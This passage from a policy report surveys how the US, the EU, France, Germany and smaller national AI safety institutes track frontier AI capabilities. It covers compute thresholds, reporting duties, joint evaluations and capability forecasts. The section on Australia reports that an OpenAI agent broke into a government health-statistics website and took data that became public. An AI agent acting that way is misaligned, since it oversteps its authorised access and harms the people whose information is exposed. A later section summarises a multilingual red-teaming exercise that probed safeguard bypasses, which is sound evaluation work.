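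None of the three proposals has passed either chamber. Any that Congress hasn't enacted by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority. They may also need to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, because Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would make it harder for the United States to compete with China. The accord he signed leaves some room for compromise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its signatories accept that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense.

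## The European Union: from AI Watch to the AI Office

The European Union already has much of the legal power that the three American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information about the most capable models on the European market, test them and fine their developers. But most of those developers are American, and the office's powers are much weaker over a model that its developer never releases in Europe.

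### What AI Watch counted

The Commission first tried to monitor AI through AI Watch, which its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, started in December 2018 to follow the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The project had little to do with powerful models. Its researchers estimated how much companies and governments were investing in AI, mapped the firms and universities working on it around the world, compared national strategies and collected examples of AI in public services. They put the EU's investment in 2019 at roughly €8 billion to €9 billion, while the Commission wanted €20 billion a year. These figures helped ministers judge whether Europe was keeping up with America and China, which was mainly what they wanted to know.

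These figures on investment, active organisations and uptake give little indication of how near transformative AI is, because none of them measures what a model can do. A country could double its AI investment by buying invoice-sorting software. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, a count of active organisations would have given OpenAI no more weight than a company selling that software. Figures on uptake would be more useful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change the economy slowly, through ordinary workplaces, but they would give almost no warning of a sudden advance in a Californian laboratory.

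### The 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, made monitoring a duty for companies that develop general-purpose models. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't easily judge this before anyone has tested a model, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

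Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the necessary figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for every token, its training took

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the threshold. The Act counts operations cumulatively, so Meta would have crossed the line about a quarter of the way through training, after some 4.1 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and the same training data would have needed only about a thirteenth of the threshold. (Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

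A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so officials could hear about a model before it is finished, which would not be possible with a capability test. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of users.

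The main objection is that training compute is becoming a worse stand-in for capability. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations three years later using less than 4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 50 times the threshold, so the presumption also covers models well behind the frontier. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and more of that can let it do harder tasks, as the British institute found when it raised its limits.

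How much this matters depends on the type of danger. A cheap copy of the best model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced, so missing it is a small failure for a law concerned with the frontier. But if the original could help someone make a biological weapon, the copy can too, however far the frontier has moved. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and the American export controls on computers suggest that it will have to do so repeatedly. Compute is a poor final test, but it still seems a good first filter, since developers know the figure early and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of euros is hard to disguise.

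### What developers must report

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it follows the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to file a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days for a death.

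Two less noticed parts of the code come closer to tracking transformative AI. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. The AI Office can therefore expect to receive forecasts from the people with the best information. But these people have a reason to forecast later dates, since an early date invites scrutiny. Most of what they send the office is also confidential, although METR's review of Anthropic showed that an outside reader can add a lot to a company's own account.

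### The AI Office's powers

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them work on the safety of advanced models, because the office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) points out that the office now collects advice on making European AI more competitive while enforcing the rules on AI developers. This gives it a reason to enforce the rules leniently on a European company it is trying to help, and it could also be accused of treating that company's American rivals too harshly.

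The Commission's most useful power for tracking AI is probably the power to request information. It can require a developer to provide documents and answer questions by a set date, and can fine the developer for a misleading reply. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute has more experience of testing but none of these powers.

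The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but officials who ignored one would have to explain why if the danger turned out to be real. The panel can also issue alerts about models below the compute threshold, which partly makes up for the threshold's weakness.

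These powers are weakest over models that companies use only internally. The Act mainly covers models on the European market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, exempts some purely internal uses but suggests that models with systemic risk should always meet the Act's obligations for such models. It is unclear how far this applies to a model that an American company trains and uses only in America, and the AI Office would struggle to enforce it there.

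### What the office's own experts expect

The experts the AI Office consults have noticed the same gap. In April 2026 the office convened more than 100 of them for the first meeting of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI. They included technical researchers, investors, people from think tanks and nine European AI developers, including Mistral. The office published their findings on 15 July, though not as a Commission position.

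According to Agenda Digitale, the experts thought AI might match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks within the next decade, or sooner. They noted that leading developers increasingly use their best models to automate research on the next ones, and use them internally before any public release. This leaves public authorities with an incomplete picture of the models' abilities and risks. They also thought the next one or two years would probably determine whether Europe could still do anything meaningful about its position.

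The experts mostly discussed access to frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that they considered less advanced models an imperfect substitute for frontier models, which companies are developing mainly overseas. They wanted a clear assessment of Europe's leverage over the supply chain. Access also affects tracking, because if an American company keeps its best model out of Europe, the AI Office may lose its clearest legal route to examining it.

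### The case for guaranteed access

That possibility became much more realistic in June 2026. A group of AI researchers had just published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about European decline. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes their view that AI's effect will "match or exceed that of the industrial revolution" and arrive in years, not decades. In the scenario, the American government rations Europe's computing power. *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) recounts that within days of the scenario's publication, the real American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its most advanced models, which the scenario had placed in 2029.

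In September, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera et al., 2026) proposed what the Union and its members should do. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group behind it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead editor. The group's senior council includes the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

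Two other members, Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion, are more surprising. Acemoglu made the low estimate of AI's effect on American productivity, and Aghion helped develop the bottleneck model of growth. Their membership doesn't show that they have changed their minds, because *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is explicitly not a consensus document, and someone who doubts explosive growth can still think Europe should prepare for the chance of it.

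The group took no money or direction from companies, governments or EU institutions, but this doesn't rule out funding from charitable foundations. Its industry members could comment on drafts but not vote on them. One of the research leads works at GovAI, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. This is a much weaker connection than funding for the strategy itself would be, but the same few organisations appear often in this field.

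Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a continent can thrive in a world with transformative AI only if it has guaranteed access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Europe could build such systems itself or secure access to foreign ones. They focus on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Revenue figures support this focus. Clemens Fuest, another member, told Reuters in *Top-Ökonomen warnen vor Abstieg Europas im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) that Europe's model developers together earn less than 2% of what just two American competitors earn.

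The group would secure access partly by hosting foreign models in data centres on European soil. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the group wants 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, describes this as building three times what exists today, but the world total is growing too. If it quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need 12 times its present capacity. The price is a commitment of €100 billion, along with €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). Schnitzer told Reuters that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres, which would cost around €1.3 trillion.

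The group also proposes that willing member states form an alliance to use Europe's strong positions in the supply chain. The most important position belongs to ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips.

Data centres in Europe would make it harder for a foreign government to cut off a model already running there. They would help much less if that government stopped a company from exporting its next model, and at the present pace of progress the old model would soon be a poor substitute. ASML's machines are more useful against an export ban, because the United States also needs advanced chips. But a threat to withhold the machines is credible only if European governments would accept the retaliation, and several of them would have to agree on when to make the threat.

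### Proposals for better tracking

Some of the strategy's more than 40 recommendations would also improve tracking. *Ökonomen warnen vor Marginalisierung Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, a summary of a statement by Fuest's ifo Institute, describes plans to bring frontier AI expertise into EU institutions and to develop hardware that lets outsiders verify its security and how it is used. Foreign companies could then host their models in Europe with less fear of theft, and inspectors could check whether countries were complying with future AI agreements. Such hardware might also let the AI Office compare the training compute a company declares with the computation its chips performed. The office would need many more specialists to interpret the results.

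RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that European governments differ widely in how well they understand frontier AI. It proposes an "AGI Preparedness Report", led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. Such a report could get the attention of heads of government, which an evaluation score rarely does, but they would need repeated reports to see a trend.

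Schnitzer and colleagues left out several large subjects, including how to support the adoption of AI. That is reasonable for a 200-page document, but it means the strategy is most useful if limited access to the best models is holding Europe back. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, European firms could have full access and still gain little for years because they hadn't reorganised their work.

### The response so far

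The Commission's own recent plans put adoption first. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special representative for industrial AI, gave Commission president Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint for using AI in six areas, including healthcare and advanced manufacturing. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that the blueprint had been due in March 2027 but came early because AI was advancing so fast. The blueprint and the strategy share a goal of 15% of the world's computing capacity, though Snabe may not have taken the number from the strategy. The Commission is considering his recommendations and will assess progress in March, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare*.

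That leaves little time if the most urgent estimates are right. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) attributes the deadline to the EU's own envoy, and three of those months would have passed by the start of March.

France and the Netherlands have moved towards the kind of cooperation the strategy recommends, but on a far smaller scale. On 3 December their leaders announced that eight large companies would work together on AI, with Mistral and ASML developing computing capacity in Europe. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that another 80 companies presented projects worth just over €3 billion, about 3% of the €100 billion that Schnitzer and colleagues want Europe to commit. Von der Leyen told the same conference that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the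 past year.

### France and Germany

France set up a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It didn't create a new legal entity, so INESIA depends on what its members contribute. This arrangement let INESIA start quickly with experienced staff, but it could make a long series of tests harder to maintain when members have other priorities.

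In Germany the closest public body is the Federal Office for Information Security, which studies the security of AI systems as part of its cybersecurity work. Bitkom, the trade association for Germany's digital industry, wants a broader effort. In *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026), it considers it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and urges the government to analyse in depth how to prepare. Bitkom also wants more support for its own industry's competitiveness, so it has an interest in making the matter sound urgent. But the analysis would cost very little compared with the data centres, and it could help the government identify which developments to watch for before committing to them.

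## Other national institutes and joint international assessments

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia also have AI safety institutes, but these have far less money than Britain's, and most of the companies that build the leading models are based in other countries. The five institutes therefore share work through an international network. They can also draw on two broader assessments, the International AI Safety Report and a set of capability indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

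### Five small institutes

| Country | Start | Host | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years, plus later pledges | Apparently not published | None announced | Research, some joint testing |
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Apparently not published | About 30 in March 2026 | None announced | Guides, standards and testing tools |
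| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | Apparently not published | 8 at launch, about 30 planned | Has a basis in law but is not a regulator | Research, evaluation and help for Korean companies |
| Singapore | May 2024 | IMDA, a government agency, with a centre at Nanyang Technological University | No separate figure | Apparently not published | None announced | Research and testing methods |
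| Australia | Announced November 2025, operating in 2026 | Industry department | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Apparently not published | None | Monitoring, testing and advice |

Australia's grant averages about A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's annual budget at A$120 million, 16 times as much. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, puts the Singaporean institute's at around A$11 million. The only figure Singapore itself publishes is a S$50 million grant for the whole Digital Trust Centre. That grant began 19 months before the government made the centre its AI safety institute.

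Canada's institute mainly pays for research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) describes two streams, one for questions chosen by researchers and one for projects directed by the government. The first receives C$27 million through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. When the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before release, according to The Logic. In its June 2026 AI strategy, Canada promised to expand its ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy includes C$50 million for the institute, but it is unclear whether this adds to the original C$50 million.

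Japan's institute concentrates on helping companies check their own systems. It has published guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in September 2025 it released free software based on them. It is only now building the means to test frontier models itself. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute finds it hard to act quickly because it involves twelve ministries and agencies and five other organisations, with different rules for handling information. Civil service pay also makes it hard to hire specialists. In December 2025 the Cabinet approved a plan to double the staff immediately, but three months later the institute still had only about 30 people.

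South Korea's institute has a stronger legal basis than Britain's. Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act provides for its operation (Smart City Korea, 2024), so a minister could not quietly abolish the role. But the Act doesn't make it an enforcer. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, its first director stressed that it is not a regulator and would not hinder Korean companies' expansion abroad. One of its goals is to help those companies make their products safe. This work is useful, but it also gives the institute a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

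Australia's institute has the broadest monitoring role of the five. One of its four teams tracks new AI developments and the harm AI causes in use, and another tests advanced systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law, included plans to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The documents state that the institute "has no statutory powers". It relies on memorandums of understanding with AI companies. Japan's institute signed a similar agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

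Unlike the British institute, none of the five seems to publish regular results for new frontier models. Their governments would learn about a sudden advance mainly from Britain, METR, Epoch, or the companies.

### Australia's proposed regulator

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*, the information the agent took has become public, and OpenAI has apologised for the breach and its slow response.

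On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate compulsory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them, with technical advice from the institute. Law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include allowing independent evaluation of models and reporting incidents quickly. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which models would be covered.

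The incident rules would give Australia evidence that international reports could not supply in time, since officials need to know within days when an agent has entered their systems. The evaluation duty could matter more for tracking, because it would give a fairly small country a right that Britain still lacks. But a company could respond by withholding its best model from Australia, and the market may be too small for that to cost the company much.

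### The network of institutes

The international network began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. A July presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the same ten. The list does not include China or India, despite the size of their AI industries.

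The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said in its 2024 founding statement that its members aimed to advance AI safety. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government described this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new purpose is narrower, but members with different views on regulation can share it, because they can want reliable tests without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

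Two months later the network published its points of agreement and open questions about evaluation. Its members agreed, for example, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This rules out the common mistake of using a score from a test designed for one question to answer another. The members have since met in Seoul to continue work on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

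### A joint test in ten languages

The network's second joint exercise, in 2025, examined whether the safeguards on AI models work as well in other languages as they do in English. Singapore's institute led it. The teams took two open-weight models and tried more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on them, in ten languages that ranged from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas:

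- privacy
- violent crime
- non-violent crime
- intellectual property
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards

An AI model and people who knew the languages both marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI marker's reliability also varied, so a country that relied on it alone could have mistaken a marking error for a difference between languages. The exercise's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, recommends translations that suit the local culture, more testing of the instructions given to the AI marker, and clearer guidance for human markers.

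A third exercise applied the same approach to AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored.

Neither exercise measures how close transformative AI is. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu has a weak safeguard, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could do most jobs or speed up science. The joint exercises also don't cover the unreleased models in which METR found the clearest signs of faster AI research.

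Joint tests can still make other measurements of progress more trustworthy. Suppose three institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get success rates of 40%, 50% and 60%. The differences come from the tools, the marking or chance. If the institute that got 50% later reports 55% for a new model, its government shouldn't treat the rise as progress.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

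The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. It includes no original tests and recommends no policies.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. A team of writers drafts the text, with advice and comments from a wide range of specialists. More than 100 independent experts have contributed, including a panel nominated by more than 30 countries, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. International bodies such as the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations also have representatives on the panel. The experts have full discretion over the content, so governments can't remove passages they object to.

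Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, so British taxpayers pay for at least part of the work. The full cost seems to be unpublished. The report also shares contributors with *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Bengio sits on the strategy's senior council, and Daniel Privitera, its lead editor, was the lead writer of the report's first full edition. Agreement between the two documents about the pace of AI is therefore not independent confirmation.

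### What its two editions expect by 2030

The January 2025 edition said that AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It was more definite about training compute, projecting that if recent trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. These figures imply that growth would slow, from about 4.6 times a year for the first three years to about 3.2 times a year for the next four.

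The February 2026 edition looked ahead to 2030 and again considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Progress might slow or stop because data or energy ran short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The main change was new evidence that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

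Extending that half-hour to the start of 2030 shows planners how wide the range is. If the length of tasks doubled every seven months, as METR found for the period since 2019, it would reach about 50 hours, a little more than a working week. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Someone who could hand an AI a week's programming would still manage the project, but might not need to if the AI could take on a year's.

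The half-hour figure soon went out of date. By May 2026, METR had found that AI could complete 3.1-hour software tasks, six times as long, 80% of the time. Because the report is yearly, its team also publishes shorter "key updates" to try to keep it current. The first, in October 2025, explained that recent gains had come largely from new training methods and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from making models bigger. This was a more useful warning for anyone who tracks AI through training compute, as the EU does with its threshold, than another statement that progress might be fast or slow.

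The wide range accurately reflects expert disagreement, but it doesn't show ministers how likely each outcome is. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels do give probabilities. A planner could use the international report to understand why experts disagree and the panels to see how many take each side.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after about five years of work with specialists in AI, psychology and education. The indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 describes abilities that machines have long had, and level 5 matches the full range of human ability in the area the scale covers.

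Experts assign a level by comparing the results of the best current systems with the written description of each level. They use published benchmarks where good ones exist and their own judgement elsewhere. On evidence up to late 2024, they placed AI as follows:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

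The scales cover some abilities that METR's software tasks miss. A nurse needs language and memory, but also has to lift patients, notice when someone is frightened and recognise the limits of their knowledge. An AI at level 5 in language and level 2 in manipulation couldn't do the job. The profile of levels is more directly relevant to Karnofsky's jobs clause than a single capability index, though it leaves out the price of using AI instead of people.

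The indicators are much less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving. They have only five levels, so AI can improve a great deal without moving up a level, and the steps between levels may be unequal, as on Epoch's index. The ratings also go out of date quickly. They predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's time horizon for the best models rose at least 16-fold in about a year after its release. The OECD presented the 2025 indicators as a first version and asked for comments and better benchmarks, which suggests it expected to revise them.

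In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD described four scenarios it considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. In the last, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all of the abilities the report covers. The scenarios span a similar range to the one in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, but a government can more easily test a plan against separate scenarios. For example, a retraining programme that works only if progress slows or stalls fails in two of the four.

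Scenarios help with tracking only if somebody keeps comparing them with events. METR's findings at Anthropic point towards acceleration, but they cover only one company for about a year. A single update of the nine scales could show whether improvement extends to robots and social skills or is mostly confined to work that a computer can check.

### Own tests or shared ones

The simplest argument for sharing is cost. The Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes together have budgets of roughly A$30 million a year, about a quarter of the British institute's. If each repeated the British institute's cyber tests, all three would spend much of their money learning nearly the same thing, since a model's ability to attack networks doesn't depend on the country. Companies are also more likely to give early access to one well-known institute than to a dozen small ones. Every extra copy of a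 secret test also makes a leak more likely.

Canada wants to take sharing further. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney and AI minister Evan Solomon have been promoting a "global technology stability board", modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system. Such a board could have more authority than a network of institutes. But financial supervisors can usually compel banks to hand over data, and most AI institutes have no such power over AI companies. Without that power, the board would mostly depend on what companies chose to tell it.

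One argument for national testing is independence. Anthropic has already withheld a model from the British institute, so countries that rely on British results lost that evidence too. A government without its own specialists also can't tell whether someone else's findings apply to it. Some questions are purely local, such as whether an AI system gives safe medical advice in Korean or can break into the software that Australian hospitals use. In December, Solomon announced another C$2 million for the Canadian institute to study cyber defence. Days earlier, Canada's government had disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

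Australian MP Kate Chaney also argues for the institute on economic grounds. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she writes that spending up to A$100 million a year on it, about 13 times its present average budget, could make Australia a world leader in a growing industry. That might be a good investment, but her argument is about exports, and a country could sell excellent AI testing services without learning sooner than anyone else that a transformation had begun.

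Shared assessments seem the better use of a small budget for tracking capabilities, provided each country keeps enough specialists to question them and to repeat an important test. Each country has to measure AI's effects on its own economy, however, because no foreign institute will do so. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. If that share rose quickly, or if young Canadians stopped finding work in the occupations most exposed to AI, Canadian surveys and payroll records would show it. Asking the same questions every year costs far less than running a frontier testing laboratory, and the results would be useful even if AI changed the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
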